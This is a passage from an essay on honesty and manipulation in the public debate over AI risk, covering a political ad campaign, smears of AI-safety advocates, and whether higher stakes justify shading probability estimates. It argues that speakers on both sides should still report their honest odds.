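A candidate's old job can be a good reason to vote against him, and voters who cared about immigration may have been glad to hear of it. But the group opposed Bores because of his position on AI. On the indifference account, this is clearly manipulation, because the group chose the subject for its effect on votes. On the covert-influence account, it depends on whether viewers could easily find out what the sponsors wanted. Few people would learn that the group was concerned with AI from seeing its name at the end of the advertisement. A safety campaign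 that attacked an industry ally over his views on abortion would be open to the same complaint.

The writer Robert Wright accuses the pro-AI lobby of smearing Senator Bernie Sanders and the researchers Max Tegmark and David Krueger as stooges of China. Wright is a critic of the lobby, so his examples are worth checking. If he is right, the smear is a stronger version of the attack on motive, because it gives listeners a reason to fear the speaker as well as to ignore him. It also appeals to fear of China, as do the paid videos that present Chinese AI as a threat. People who object to fear appeals about extinction have the same reason to ask whether this fear is proportionate.

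### Whether costlier mistakes call for a stricter standard

Some advocates think people who reassure the public should meet a higher standard of proof, because their mistakes would do more harm. Everyone may die if Daniel's reassurance is wrong, while a mistaken warning from Ruth may delay some useful technology for nothing.

Governments should still consider how bad each outcome would be. If a catastrophe would be 100,000 times as bad as a pause in AI development, a pause is worth it when it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.001 percentage points. Daniel, who puts that chance at 0.1%, should then support a pause that would remove more than a hundredth of the risk. He can accept this without changing his estimate, and it doesn't justify telling him that the risk is 10%.

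Critics compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven is reason enough to believe in God. The writer Cory Doctorow, posting as mostlysignssomeportents (2026), makes this comparison in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*. He doesn't believe that current techniques will lead to intelligence. For someone who shares that view, multiplying a huge loss by a baseless probability is a poor guide to policy, especially since one could invent an equally huge loss from pausing, such as a plague that only AI could have stopped. The comparison is less fair to people who have evidence for a probability of several per cent.

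The burden of proof can also shift the other way. One reader of Landau Taylor's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* complained that the essay invoked an "asymmetric burden of proof" against those who forecast AI progress. Whoever carries the burden loses when the evidence is unclear, so each side has an interest in placing it on the other.

High stakes create a duty to take more care. A doctor should check a lump more thoroughly than a bruise before telling a patient not to worry, and someone who tells millions of people not to worry about AI should check more thoroughly still. The duty applies equally to someone campaigning for an AI pause that might delay a cure. But being careful is different from leaning towards the safer answer. If the doctor thinks there is a 5% chance that the lump is cancer, she can urge a biopsy because so much is at stake, but she should still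 say 5% when the patient asks for the odds.
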